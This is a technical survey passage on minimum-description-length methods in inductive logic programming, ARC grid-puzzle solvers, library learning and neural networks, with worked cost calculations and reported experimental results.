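Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of program synthesis that learns logical rules. The learner receives background facts, positive examples of which the target relation is true, and negative examples of which it is false. The rule

f(X) ← prime(X)

states that f is true of any number that is prime. It has two literals, the conclusion f(X) and the condition prime(X). A program is a set of such rules, and it covers an example if it implies that the relation holds there.

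Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, give a program the cost

number of literals + false positives + false negatives.

The literals stand for L(H) and the errors for L(D|H). One error counts as much as one literal unless the user sets other weights.

A program without rules misses every positive example, so its score, which the search minimises, equals the number of positive examples. A rule with one condition has two literals and adds 2 to the score. If the rule covers only one positive example, it removes one error and the total rises by 1. A rule lowers the score only if it covers more new positive examples than its literals and new false positives combined, so a rule written for a single case never does. Hocquette and colleagues use this reasoning to prune the search. Making a program more specific cannot increase the number of positive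 examples it covers. If a program covers t positive examples, the search can therefore skip any more specific version with more than t literals, because that version cannot be part of the best program.

Their system, MAXSYNTH, repeats four steps:

1. Generate a small program that no constraint has yet ruled out, starting with the shortest.
2. Run it on the examples and count its errors.
3. Look for the cheapest combination of the small programs found so far.
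4. Add constraints that exclude programs which cannot be part of the best solution.

The third step uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies a set of strict logical conditions while minimising the total weight of the optional conditions it violates. Including a program violates an optional condition whose weight is the program's length, and each misclassified example violates one of weight 1. Suppose there are 20 positive examples. Rule A has 3 literals and covers 12 of them plus one negative, rule B has 4 literals and covers 6 others, and rule C has 4 literals and covers the last two. With A alone, the total weight is 3 (length) + 8 (missed positives) + 1 (covered negative) = 12. With A and B it is 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, and with all three it is 11 + 0 + 1 = 12. The solver returns A and B and leaves two positive examples as exceptions.

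Recursive programs don't go through this step, because two of them joined together can cover examples that neither covers alone. MAXSYNTH has to generate them whole. Hocquette and colleagues prove that the system returns a program of minimal cost if it runs to the end. The constraints make this practical. On one task with noise, MAXSYNTH tested 136 programs with them and 21,025 without.

Hocquette and colleagues tested the score's robustness to wrong labels by flipping a random share of the training labels and measuring accuracy on unseen cases. They compared MAXSYNTH with POPPER, the system it extends, and with the older ALEPH. POPPER searches for the smallest program that covers as many positive examples as possible and no negative ones. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions with 0, 10 and 20% of labels flipped, for three tasks on inferring game rules and one recursive task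 on lists (dropk).

| Task | MAXSYNTH | POPPER | ALEPH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iggp-rps | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 63, 59 | 100, 73, 50 |
| dropk | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 54, 54 | 55, 50, 50 |
| iggp-buttons | 80, 79, 77 | 100, 79, 63 | 100, 50, 50 |
| iggp-md | 75, 65, 58 | 100, 76, 68 | 100, 85, 73 |

A single flipped label can make POPPER reject the right rule. If the rule covers an example that is now labelled negative, POPPER cannot use it and must find narrower rules that exclude the example. MAXSYNTH keeps the rule and adds a one-unit penalty for the error. Across all 42 tasks, MAXSYNTH was significantly more accurate than POPPER on 25 and significantly less accurate on 4. On iggp-rps with 30% of the labels flipped, its accuracy was over 90%, while both other systems were below 55%.

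The iggp-md task shows how tolerating errors can do harm when the data has no noise. MAXSYNTH returned a program with 5 literals that missed two positive examples, for a total of 7. POPPER's program had 11 literals and no errors, and it was right about every test case. The two missed examples were genuine cases of a longer rule, but MAXSYNTH treated them as noise because the longer rule needed six more literals to avoid two errors. If such cases kept appearing at the same rate, the longer program would have the lower total once there were seven of them, which would take three and a half times as much data. It would also have had the lower total on the existing data if each error had counted as more than three literals. Quinlan and Rivest had the same difficulty with their small trees, and Hocquette and colleagues suggest that future work try other cost functions.

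### The same rules scored in bits

Counts of literals and errors only roughly approximate lengths in bits. Naming one of sixteen equally common conditions takes 4 bits, and giving the position of one exception among a thousand examples takes 10, but each adds 1 to the score. In *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) replace this score, which they call C-MDL, with a full message length of the kind Wallace introduced. They claim that exact lengths show when there is enough data for a more complex rule. They also claim that the code penalises rules that cover too much, so a learner can work with few or no negative examples, and that the prior guards against overly specific rules when data are scarce by giving shorter codes to more general conditions.

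Their own example is small enough to work through. The numbers from 0 to 9 are the possible cases, and the background facts state which are prime, even or odd. The training examples are f(2) and f(5), which are true, and f(3), which is false. The rule f(X) ← prime(X) covers all three, so it makes one error and its C-MDL cost is 2 + 1 = 3. Its message has these parts:

- 2.0 bits name the condition. By Sharma and colleagues' count, "prime" appears in 4 of 16 background facts, and −log₂(4/16) is 2. (They list only 14 facts, which would give 1.8 bits.)
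- 6.5 bits state two probabilities, 0.88 that a number the rule covers is a positive example and 0.86 that a number it doesn't cover is a negative one.
- 3.6 bits state that the rule covers three of the examples.
- 2.0 bits say which three of the four primes are in the training set.
- 3.4 bits give the labels, since two correct predictions and one wrong one have probability 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12.

The total is 17.5 bits. The same calculation works for other rules if the two probabilities stay fixed.

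| Rule | Literals + errors | C-MDL cost | Message in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f is never true | 0 + 2 | 2 | 26.1 |
| f is always true | 1 + 1 | 2 | 20.5 |
| f is true of primes | 2 + 1 | 3 | 17.5 |
| f is true of even numbers | 2 + 1 | 3 | 19.4 |

C-MDL ranks both rules that ignore the number above "prime", but the message is shortest with "prime". Much of the difference comes from the bits needed to say which cases are in the training set. Alice never had to send these bits, because Bob already had the inputs. Here the receiver knows only which cases are possible, so identifying the examples takes fewer bits when the rule covers few other cases. If f is always true, the examples could be any three of ten numbers, and picking them out takes log₂ 120, or 6.9, bits instead of the 2.0 needed with "prime".

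The language in this example cannot express a lookup table, because no background fact singles out one number. If it allowed the program "f(2), f(5)", the program's C-MDL score would be 2, the same as for the two trivial rules. In the message code, naming two numbers out of ten would take 5.5 bits, and the total would be about 16.0 bits, 1.5 fewer than for "prime". With three examples, a table would still be the shortest description, as it was for the sixteen leap-year labels.

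Finding the shortest message is harder than minimising C-MDL, so Sharma and colleagues first compared the scores without a proper search. They generated 10,000 random programs for each task, selected the best one under each score, and tested both on new cases. On 30 standard tasks there was no significant difference. The message-length score did better at all eight training set sizes, from 1 to 500 examples, and the largest gain was 6.8 percentage points with a single example. It also did better in 11 of 12 conditions that varied the training set's size and its share of positive examples. They then searched using an approximation of the message length, which beat C-MDL by 9.2 points when all examples were positive and by 25.9 when all were negative. If every example is positive, "f is always true" makes no errors, so a longer program cannot improve the C-MDL score. The preference for general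 conditions helped significantly only with a single training example.

With 10 to 50% noise in the training labels, the two scores again did about equally well. Sharma and colleagues suspect that their prior was too optimistic, and the numbers support this: even for noisy tasks, the prior set the expected error rate at about one in 5,000 predictions. At that rate the first exception adds about 12 bits, and a few hundred examples barely move the estimated error rate from the prior, so later exceptions add many bits too. A code with such a prior comes close to requiring an exact fit. Measuring in bits therefore still requires choosing how heavily to penalise errors, and that choice is now part of the prior.

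### MADIL and the description of grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet designed to test how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each task shows about three pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input with every cell correct. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Because there are so few examples, many programs fit all of them.

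*MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) presents a synthesiser that describes grids before transforming them. Most earlier systems chain operations such as cropping, recolouring and mirroring, and can judge a chain only when its output is complete, because an intermediate grid may look nothing like the target. MADIL instead uses patterns that can split a grid or shape into parts and rebuild it from those parts. One pattern splits a grid into a background colour and whatever lies on top of it. Another splits a single-coloured shape into its colour and a mask recording which cells it fills.

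In one of Ferré's tasks, coloured lines divide the input into four quadrants, and one quadrant contains a shape. The output shows this shape in the colour of the lines, mirrored to the right and downwards. MADIL's solution has an input model, which extracts the background colour, the line colour and the mask of the shape, and an output model, which assembles the new grid from them. A part of a model can be a pattern, an expression that computes a value from the input, or an unknown.

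The score is the length of a two-part code. The model part counts the bits needed to encode the model's size, the choice among all models of that size, and any constants and variables in it. The data part counts the bits needed to encode the actual value of each unknown in each example. Expressions add no bits to this part because the receiver can compute their values. Encoding a 10 × 10 grid cell by cell takes 332 bits, at log₂ 10 bits per cell. If the grid shows one red shape on black, it can be encoded as two colours and a mask with one bit per cell, which takes about 107 bits. The patterns thus shorten the description by about 225 bits per grid before the search has found any link between input and output.

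The search starts with a model that has one unknown for the whole input and one for the whole output. At each step it evaluates up to 100 refinements, each replacing part of the model with a pattern, an expression or a constant, and takes the one that gives the shortest description. It stops when the model predicts every training output or when no refinement shortens the description. If this greedy search fails, MADIL goes back to explore other refinements, again preferring those that compress most. Because output grids can be much smaller than input grids, Ferré divides the description length of each side by its starting value so that the search doesn't concentrate on the inputs alone.

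MADIL's language has no conditionals, so a model cannot contain one branch per example, and it can use a constant only where that constant suits all the examples. If a detail differs between examples and does not follow from the input, it stays an unknown and adds to the length of the data part. MADIL can sometimes solve a task with a model that does not fit every example. On two evaluation tasks, it predicted the test output correctly with a model that was right about only one of the two training examples.

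Ferré multiplies the data part by 100. He argues that the examples are only a small sample of the pairs the task allows, so the model should be allowed to be more complex than three examples alone would justify. Without this factor, MADIL failed 6 of 71 tasks that it could otherwise solve, while a factor of 10 worked as well as 100. Quinlan and Rivest's earlier experiments also supported giving the data part extra weight, though with much smaller weights.

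The weighting also has a drawback. Suppose a model leaves one number unknown, which takes 5 bits to encode in each of three examples, and a contrived 20-bit expression happens to compute it. Without weighting, leaving the number unknown is shorter, at 15 bits. With the factor of 100, it counts as 1,500 bits, so the expression is strongly preferred. Ferré examined 21 tasks from the public training set for which MADIL had found a model that fitted all the examples but failed on a test case. The main cause was contrived expressions that compensated for a wrong decomposition of the grids. He writes that MDL ought to penalise them strongly, and suggests revising both the code for expressions and the weighting.

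Favouring short descriptions can also build coincidences in the examples into the model. In the quadrant task every training grid has a black background, so writing "black" into the model shortens the description, although the task would work the same way with any background colour. After the search, MADIL therefore replaces constants and patterns in the input model with unknowns wherever this doesn't make its predictions less accurate. This lengthens the description but lets the model apply to more inputs.

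MADIL found models that fitted all the training examples for 69 of 400 public evaluation tasks that Ferré had not looked at, and 57 of these models were also right on the tests. It scored 15.1% on this set, counting partial credit, and 7% on the private tasks of the 2024 ARC Prize competition. MADIL is of interest for its method, since other systems have scored much higher. Icecuber, a brute-force system that won the 2020 competition, had reached 20.6% on the private set, and the highest score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%, from the MindsAI team's system based on language models. OpenAI's o3 had scored 82.8% on the evaluation tasks. It scored only a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, when that appeared in March 2025, but frontier models now score about 95% on it.

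MADIL finds long programs with little search. The 57 correct models had 15 components on average and up to 46, whereas brute-force searches of ARC programs usually stop at a depth of three or four. It found 54 of its 69 solutions on the first greedy pass, and 80% of them within 20 seconds on a single processor. It also solved 16 tasks that Icecuber did not, although Icecuber solved about twice as many overall.

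Description length can also lead the search astray. Among 62 training tasks that MADIL's language could express but its search had missed, Ferré found 21 where the route to the solution passed through a step that made the description longer. The complete solution would have been shorter than anything the search returned, but the greedy search never got past that step. In another 15 tasks, MADIL kept too few alternative descriptions of the grids to notice the right refinement. Many other tasks need concepts that the language lacks, such as overlapping objects, spirals or rules with conditions. (CompressARC also applies description length to ARC puzzles, but with a neural network.)

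### Libraries of named fragments

Ferré wrote MADIL's patterns by hand. A synthesiser can also extend its own language through library learning, which means naming fragments that recur in the programs it has already written and reusing them by name. The best-known example is DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, which alternates between "wake" and "sleep" phases. In the wake phase, a neural network guides the search for programs that solve a set of tasks. In the sleep phase, the system expands its library with fragments that make those programs shorter. A later system, Stitch, by Matthew Bowers and colleagues, treats the sleep phase as a separate compression problem and chooses fragments greedily.

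If length means the number of primitives, operations and names in a program, a six-part fragment that occurs in five programs takes 30 parts when written out each time. Defining it once in the library takes 6 parts and calling it five times takes 5, which saves 19. With two uses, the saving is 4. Defining a fragment that is used only once would add 1 part to the total, so it stays in its program as a special case.

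Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, use a simpler measure, the size of a fragment multiplied by the number of places where it occurs. This leaves out the length of the definition and the calls, so even a fragment used once gets a positive score. In their experiments, a fixed limit on the size of the library keeps such fragments from accumulating. They also prove that finding the best fragment is NP-complete even for very simple programs without nesting, so no known method can guarantee the best library for a large collection in reasonable time.

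Each addition to the library changes the language, and therefore the length of every later program. The Occam bound still applies to tasks that arrive after the library is fixed, but not to the tasks the fragments came from, because the library could contain complete solutions to those tasks under one-word names.

One of the models that Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested does almost exactly this, since it adds each finished solution to its library and nothing else. They studied which fragments people choose to name. Participants built black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from a few basic shapes and operations such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. They could save any intermediate result as a "helper" for later patterns. Thirty people worked through 14 patterns, each of which extended an earlier one. Another thirty worked through 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in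 each group shared a hidden component, but none was a quick modification of another.

The model that stored whole solutions completed the sequence in which patterns built on earlier patterns. It failed from the ninth grouped pattern onwards, because the component those patterns shared was never a whole solution. A model without a library ran out of computing budget at the seventh pattern in the first experiment and the ninth in the second. Participants built 92% of the patterns correctly in the first experiment and 82% in the second. They needed about four steps per pattern, compared with about nine for programs written only in the basic operations.

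Hernandez Cano and colleagues then measured how well each library compressed the solutions to the whole sequence of patterns, including those still to come. In the first experiment, people's helpers did about as well as those of a DreamCoder-style model that chose the fragments that most compressed past solutions. Both came close to the best possible choice with hindsight. In the second, people's helpers compressed the sequence better than the model's, and better than those GPT-5.2 wrote when asked to solve the same patterns in Python. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers for the tasks they expect, and that existing algorithms compress only the tasks they have seen.

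An algorithm that counts past uses treats a fragment that has occurred once as a special case. In the grouped sequence, that fragment would also appear in the next three patterns, and someone who had noticed how earlier groups worked could name it at its first appearance. However, the experiment is weaker evidence for this kind of foresight than the comparison suggests. The human library consisted of the helpers that participants created most often, so individual mistakes largely dropped out, while the compression model had only one library. Hernandez Cano and colleagues also did not build a learner that predicts future tasks, so they could not test whether prediction would reproduce people's choices.

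## Neural networks trained to minimise description length

MAXSYNTH and MADIL build programs from discrete parts, so a program's length can be measured by counting them. A neural network consists mainly of weights, the numbers that multiply signals between units, and ordinary training leaves these with many decimal places. A code for networks must therefore specify how many bits each weight takes. L(H) + L(D|H) can then serve as a training objective. The data term, L(D|H), is the cross-entropy loss that most training already minimises, and the length of the network, L(H), replaces the usual regularisation.

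### Writing a network down in bits

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) gives such a code for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and can carry values forward from step to step. The description states the number of units, then lists each unit's activation function, which turns its summed input into its output, followed by a constant called the bias and the unit's outgoing connections. Each connection has a target unit, a weight, and one bit to show whether the signal arrives in the same step or the next. The activation functions have fixed lengths that Lan and colleagues chose to match intuitions about simplicity. Passing the input on unchanged takes no bits, squaring it takes 2, a sigmoid takes 4 and a step function takes 8.

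Each weight is a fraction with a sign. The code for a whole number is a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves, so 5 (101 in binary) becomes 1110101. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits: one for the sign, five for the 2 and seven for the 5. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, use the same code for weights and compare 0.1 with 0.02234. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, which also takes 13 bits. The weight 0.02234 is smaller but takes 57 bits, because as a fraction it is 1117/50,000.

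### Why small weights are not always simple

The standard penalties, L1 and L2 regularisation, rank these two weights the other way round. L1 adds up the absolute values of the weights and L2 adds up their squares, so both penalise 0.1 more than 0.02234, and L2 penalises it twenty times as much. L2 is closely related to weight decay, which plays a part in the delayed generalisation of modular arithmetic networks.

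Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, object to L1 and L2 regularisation because a small weight can hold a lot of information in its digits. The sixteen leap-year labels from 1893 to 1908, written after a binary point, make 0.0001000000010001, or about 0.063 in decimal, so a single weight can contain the entire lookup table. Both L1 and L2 penalise this weight less than a weight of 0.1, but encoding it as the fraction 4113/65,536 takes 63 bits. The network would also need units that could read the digits, and Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably never reach such a contrived weight. A network is more likely to memorise by tuning its weights to several decimal places to reproduce accidental frequencies in the training sample, and L1 and L2 do not penalise the number of decimal places.

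Regularisers such as L2 can also heavily penalise a weight that can be encoded in few bits. Lan and colleagues hand-built a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design in which "gates" control what the memory keeps. The network can count exactly only if its gates are fully open or fully shut, which requires large weights. Lan and colleagues used 127 because 128 has one more binary digit. A weight of 127 takes only 19 bits to encode, but it adds its square, 16,129, to the L2 sum.

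### Evolving networks instead of training them

Gradient descent cannot minimise the length of the fraction code because that length has no useful gradient. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 raises its length from 13 bits to 51, and moving it slightly further may lower it again. In their 2021 experiments, Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It kept a population of 125,000 networks, repeatedly picked two at random, discarded the one with the longer total description, and added a randomly altered copy of the other. An alteration could add or remove a unit or connection, change an activation function, or change the numerator or denominator of a weight.

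The networks had to predict the next symbol in strings from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The simplest, aⁿbⁿ, contains every string with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network could predict these strings by memorising the lengths in its training set or by counting. The algorithm used 500 strings with n no higher than 22 to evolve a network with a single hidden unit, which adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b. The network is so small that Lan and colleagues could trace the value of each unit and prove that its probabilities are correct for every n, to within one in a million. They gave a similar proof for a network that adds binary numbers, which evolved from the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. They also trained ordinary recurrent networks in 84 configurations. None correctly predicted every predictable symbol in the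 longer test strings of any counting language, although the best came within 0.2 percentage points of perfect accuracy on most of these languages.

The method failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly matched parentheses and brackets. To know which closing symbol must come next, a network needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recently opened symbol first. Lan and colleagues designed a network with a stack by hand, and its total description length was 147,804 bits. The best network the algorithm found had a description length of 148,497 bits and matched some strings wrongly. The correct network therefore scored better on the objective by 693 bits, but the search never found it. One explanation Lan and colleagues offer is that half a stack may be useless, so no series of small improvements leads to a whole one. MADIL's greedy search missed some solutions in the same way.

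The objective could also favour an imperfect network. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which adds an equal number of c's, one of three runs on 500 strings produced a perfect network. But another run produced the network with the lowest description length on the training data, and that network predicted only 97.6% of the predictable symbols correctly.

The 2024 LSTM study was designed to separate the effect of the objective from that of the search. Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations, with L1, L2 or no penalty and with other common safeguards against overfitting. The training strings had n up to 21. The best network was right up to n = 72, then began to accept strings with one b too few because its counter leaked slightly. It predicted the training data as well as the hand-built LSTM did. But under MDL, where lower is better, the hand-built network scored about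 3,900 and no network near the trained one scored below about 5,900, mostly because the trained weights had many digits. Lan and colleagues also varied the hand-built weights in two random directions. With L1 or L2, some of the neighbouring networks had better scores but worse accuracy, while with MDL the hand-built network scored best. They searched only a small part of the space, so better or worse networks may lie elsewhere.

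### Six languages and four objectives

Abudy and colleagues extended this test to six languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1, Dyck-2, Arithmetic and Toy-English. Dyck-1 has only one kind of bracket, Arithmetic consists of nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and Toy-English has sentences such as "dogs think that dogs chase dogs". For each language they already had a correct network, meaning one whose probabilities matched those of the grammar that generated the strings. They took some of these networks from the earlier work and built those for Arithmetic and Toy-English by hand.

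Abudy and colleagues put the correct network into the starting population of a genetic algorithm, along with random networks. The algorithm ran for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours on 500 training strings. It minimised either the data term alone or the data term plus the network's encoded length, an L1 penalty or an L2 penalty. When it minimised the data term alone, they capped the network's length at about three times that of the correct network, to stop it growing without limit.

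A random test set would contain few rare strings, so they tested on every string up to a certain length, weighted by its true probability. For aⁿbⁿ, this meant every n up to 1,000 beyond the longest training string. They could also calculate the best possible score exactly. The table shows how far, in per cent, each evolved network's test score was from that optimum.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
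| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2* | 11.4* | 13.0* |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2* | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5* | 10.7* | 15.1* |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1* | 21.3* | 12.5* |
| Arithmetic | −0.4 | 1.0* | 1.4* | 7.0* |
| Toy-English | 2.0* | 12.6* | 21.0* | 39.4* |

An asterisk marks a network that gave zero probability to a symbol that occurs in the test set. Its true score is infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁰, which amounts to about 33 bits per occurrence.

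The lengths for Toy-English show what the other networks gained by growing.

| Toy-English network | Bits for the network | Bits for the training data | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-built | 870 | 2,232.7 | 3,102.7 |
| MDL | 414 | 2,232.0 | 2,646.0 |
| L1 | 1,215 | 2,209.3 | 3,424.3 |
| L2 | 1,330 | 2,202.4 | 3,532.4 |
| No penalty | 2,625 | 2,142.4 | 4,767.4 |

The network evolved without a penalty describes the training sentences in 90 fewer bits than the hand-built one, but takes 1,755 more bits to state. It stored information specific to those 500 sentences, and its predictions on the full language were the worst of all. The L1 run supports the objection about precision. It reduced the sum of the absolute weights from 49 to 15, but the network's length rose from 870 bits to 1,215.

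Training with MDL also produced a Toy-English network that gives zero probability to at least one continuation the grammar allows. That continuation cannot have occurred in the training sentences, because a single occurrence would have made the training score infinite. Leaving it out could therefore only save bits. Similarly, a leap-year rule learned from the years 1901 to 2099 is shorter without a clause about centuries and still fits every year in that range.

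On Dyck-2, MDL selected a network 2.0% off the optimum although a correct one was available. This contradicts Abudy and colleagues' description of MDL as selecting perfect solutions over approximations. The approximate network takes 327 bits. In another run, the algorithm shortened the correct network to 490 bits without losing accuracy. The extra 163 bits would have saved only about 9 bits in encoding the 500 training strings. Based on the differences in training and test scores, the correct network would have the shorter total description length only after an estimated 3,500 to 9,300 strings. Lan and colleagues used 20,000 strings for this language in 2021, and their correct network did have the shorter total.

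That other run came from a second experiment, in which the algorithm could change only weights and biases. With MDL, the network stayed within 0.8% of the optimum on every language and never gave a valid symbol zero probability. The alternatives stayed within 1.3% on the three languages that need only counting, so the choice of penalty hardly mattered there. On Toy-English, the network was 12.7% off the optimum with L1, 39.3% with L2, and 38.4% with no penalty.

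In a third experiment, Abudy and colleagues started with correct networks and trained them by gradient descent on the three counting languages, with L1, L2 or no penalty. All the networks moved away from the correct solution. On Dyck-1, the deviation rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2, and the encoded weights grew from 148 bits to about 5,000 as simple fractions turned into long decimals. The experiment could not include MDL because its length term has no gradient.

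These experiments compare objectives but do not show whether any search would find the correct networks from scratch. Starting from a correct network is a fair way to expose a bad objective, since a good one should not favour moving away from it. But the failure on Dyck-2 in 2021 shows how much the starting point can matter. The penalties also differed in strength. With a coefficient of 1, which Abudy and colleagues used for gradient descent, L1 adds 49 to the score of the hand-built Toy-English network, while MDL adds 870. They report no trials of a stronger L1 or L2 penalty, though the earlier studies by Lan and colleagues had tried several coefficients without finding a perfect network. The networks are also tiny. The largest correct one takes 967 bits, and each evolutionary run used 252 processor cores.

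### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Larger networks need gradient descent, which requires a description length that changes smoothly with the weights. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had proposed one in 1993, when they minimised the combined encoding length of a network's weights and errors. In their scheme, Alice learns a bell curve for each weight, with a centre and a width, and sends a value drawn at random from it instead of an exact weight. She encodes the value using a prior she and Bob have agreed on, a distribution describing which values are likely before training.

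A precise value would still take many bits, but Alice gets some of them back. She needs random digits to make the random draw, and she can take them from a second message. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can repeat her training, reconstruct the bell curves, and work out which digits she used, which gives him the second message with no extra bits sent. Subtracting those bits leaves, for each weight, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its bell curve and the prior, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

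Suppose the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01 then takes 5.9 bits. It takes 12.6 bits if the network needs a standard deviation of 0.0001, and less than half a bit if the network can tolerate 0.5. This length accounts for precision and has a gradient. A weight that stores the sixteen leap-year labels legibly needs a standard deviation of no more than about half the place value of its last binary digit, so it takes about 16 bits, as many as the labels. In 2024, Lan and colleagues thought that Hinton and van Camp's method and its successors were still vulnerable to small but highly informative weights. That concern does not seem to apply when each weight's standard deviation is learned and counted in the description length.

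The objective limited these codes, because a prior that treats every weight separately cannot give a short code to a network whose weights follow a pattern, even if a short program could generate them all. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that such methods have shown how far trained networks can be compressed, but have not yet produced a regulariser that reliably improves generalisation.

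### CompressARC

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, applied a similar smooth description length to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC. Their system, CompressARC, trains a separate, randomly initialised network of 76,000 weights for each puzzle, using only that puzzle without its test answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, reports that the work won a third-place paper award and that CompressARC uses only gradient descent, with no branching search.

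The method starts from an imaginary program that prints the complete puzzle, including an answer grid. The program generates random noise from a stored seed, and the network turns the noise into colour probabilities for every cell. A second seed then determines which colours are drawn. By choosing a longer seed one can steer the draws, and the number of extra bits is close to a KL divergence for the noise and to the cross-entropy for the colours. The loss is therefore

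KL divergence of the noise + cross-entropy of the known grids.

The method doesn't need actual seeds, because the loss uses only their expected lengths. The loss doesn't include the answer grid, which the network fills in as a by-product of describing the other grids briefly. A program could instead print a stored copy of the puzzle with an arbitrary answer, but that program would be long, and Liao and Gu expect its answer to be wrong.

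In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the colour of a box depends on its position. After 50 training steps, CompressARC drew the lines in the right places. By step 350 it coloured the side boxes correctly, and by step 1,500 the answer was stable. Liao and Gu then examined the 18 arrays of numbers that make up the noise. The information in 14 of them had fallen to zero. The other four held the positions of the lines and a short table that assigns a colour to each direction: blue for up, green for left, red for down and yellow for right. The table is hard-coded, but the network stores it once and uses it for every example.

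CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. It had two guesses and about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. A conventional image network, also trained only on the puzzle it was trying to solve, solved 0.75%. The language models that score far higher learned from internet-scale data.

The imaginary program has to contain the weights, but the loss in the published algorithm counts only the length of the seeds. Even at one bit each, the 76,000 weights would take up far more space than a puzzle with three example pairs and a test input on 10 × 10 grids, which takes about 2,300 bits to encode cell by cell. In principle, the weights could therefore memorise the puzzle without increasing the loss. The architecture partly prevents this by treating all colours and all examples alike, so the weights alone cannot single out red or the second example.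 Such details have to enter through the noise, which the loss does count.

Liao and Gu designed that architecture by hand, using the training puzzles as a guide. They argue that its complexity is justified because the program includes it only once for all puzzles, but they do not count its bits. The image network differs from CompressARC in architecture as well as loss, so we cannot tell from its low score how much of the 20% is due to description length. Liao and Gu also found that weighting the errors more heavily than the noise helped. Ferré, as well as Quinlan and Rivest, had weighted their data terms in the same way.

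The optimiser occasionally caused failures. In some repeat runs on the box puzzle, one of the four useful arrays also fell to zero, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the right answer. More often, failures came from the limits of what the layers could express. For example, in a puzzle that requires extending a pattern from the edge to the centre, CompressARC continued the pattern correctly for a short distance and guessed the rest.

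### Description length for transformers

Shaw and colleagues asked whether any description length for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, could be universal in the sense that Kolmogorov complexity is. They call a two-part code universal if its shortest description of any data set is at most a constant number of bits longer than that of any other two-part code. No finite network can achieve this, because its layers and memory are limited. They therefore call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if it approaches the universal limit as the networks grow.

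The proof constructs a transformer that acts as an interpreter for a general-purpose computer, using a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. The computer's program is stored in a series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. The interpreter's weights take a fixed number of bits to describe, and the vectors take one bit for each bit of the program. The network's description length is therefore the program's length plus a constant, however many weights the network has.

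A code built around one interpreter would be a poor training objective, so Shaw and colleagues also constructed a smooth objective. It uses the bits-back length, but each group of weights shares a prior, a mixture of Gaussians that training can adjust. Weights take few bits to encode if they cluster around a few common values, and a weight that doesn't affect the output takes none. Shaw and colleagues prove that this objective is asymptotically optimal too.

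Shaw and colleagues tested a description-length objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Transformers usually learn this for the lengths they have seen in training but fail on longer strings. Starting from random weights, they trained one network on cross-entropy alone and another on description length. They compared both with weights compiled from a correct program.

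| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Cross-entropy | not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three were right about every training string. The compiled network scores better on the objective because its description is about 3,000 times shorter than the one gradient descent found, so the optimiser was clearly the obstacle. In a smaller network with the same problem, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the failure to the prior. Its separate bell curves merged into one early on, so clustering no longer saved bits.

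The theorem would not guarantee good predictions even with a perfect optimiser, because it holds only up to a constant, like the invariance theorem, and concerns only the shortest description. The experiment also tests a single task, parity, which has a very short solution. It shows that the correct network scores much lower than the networks gradient descent found, but it does not rule out another network that scores lower than the correct one.

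### Penalising the steps of a learned program

In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise the length of a program that a network generates. Their model, the Neural Theorizer (NEO), takes a "before" and an "after" image and must produce a sequence of operations that explains the change. It also learns the operations themselves, which are stored as numbered entries in a codebook. In the simplest test, an object moves around a 10 × 10 grid in up to three steps, and the training data contains only a third of the possible combinations of moves. NEO has to infer a program from one pair of images and apply it to a new starting position.

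After each step k, NEO compares its current image with the target. It keeps the number of steps for which

λ^k × error

is smallest. If λ is above 1, each further step must reduce the error by more than that factor. The rest of the training procedure is ordinary gradient descent, which updates the network using only the chosen number of steps.

A comparison model that assigns one code to each complete change scored 0.983 out of 1 on combinations it had seen and 0 on new ones. It had in effect learned a lookup table of whole movements. NEO scored 0.933 on new combinations and 0.845 on programs of up to eight steps.

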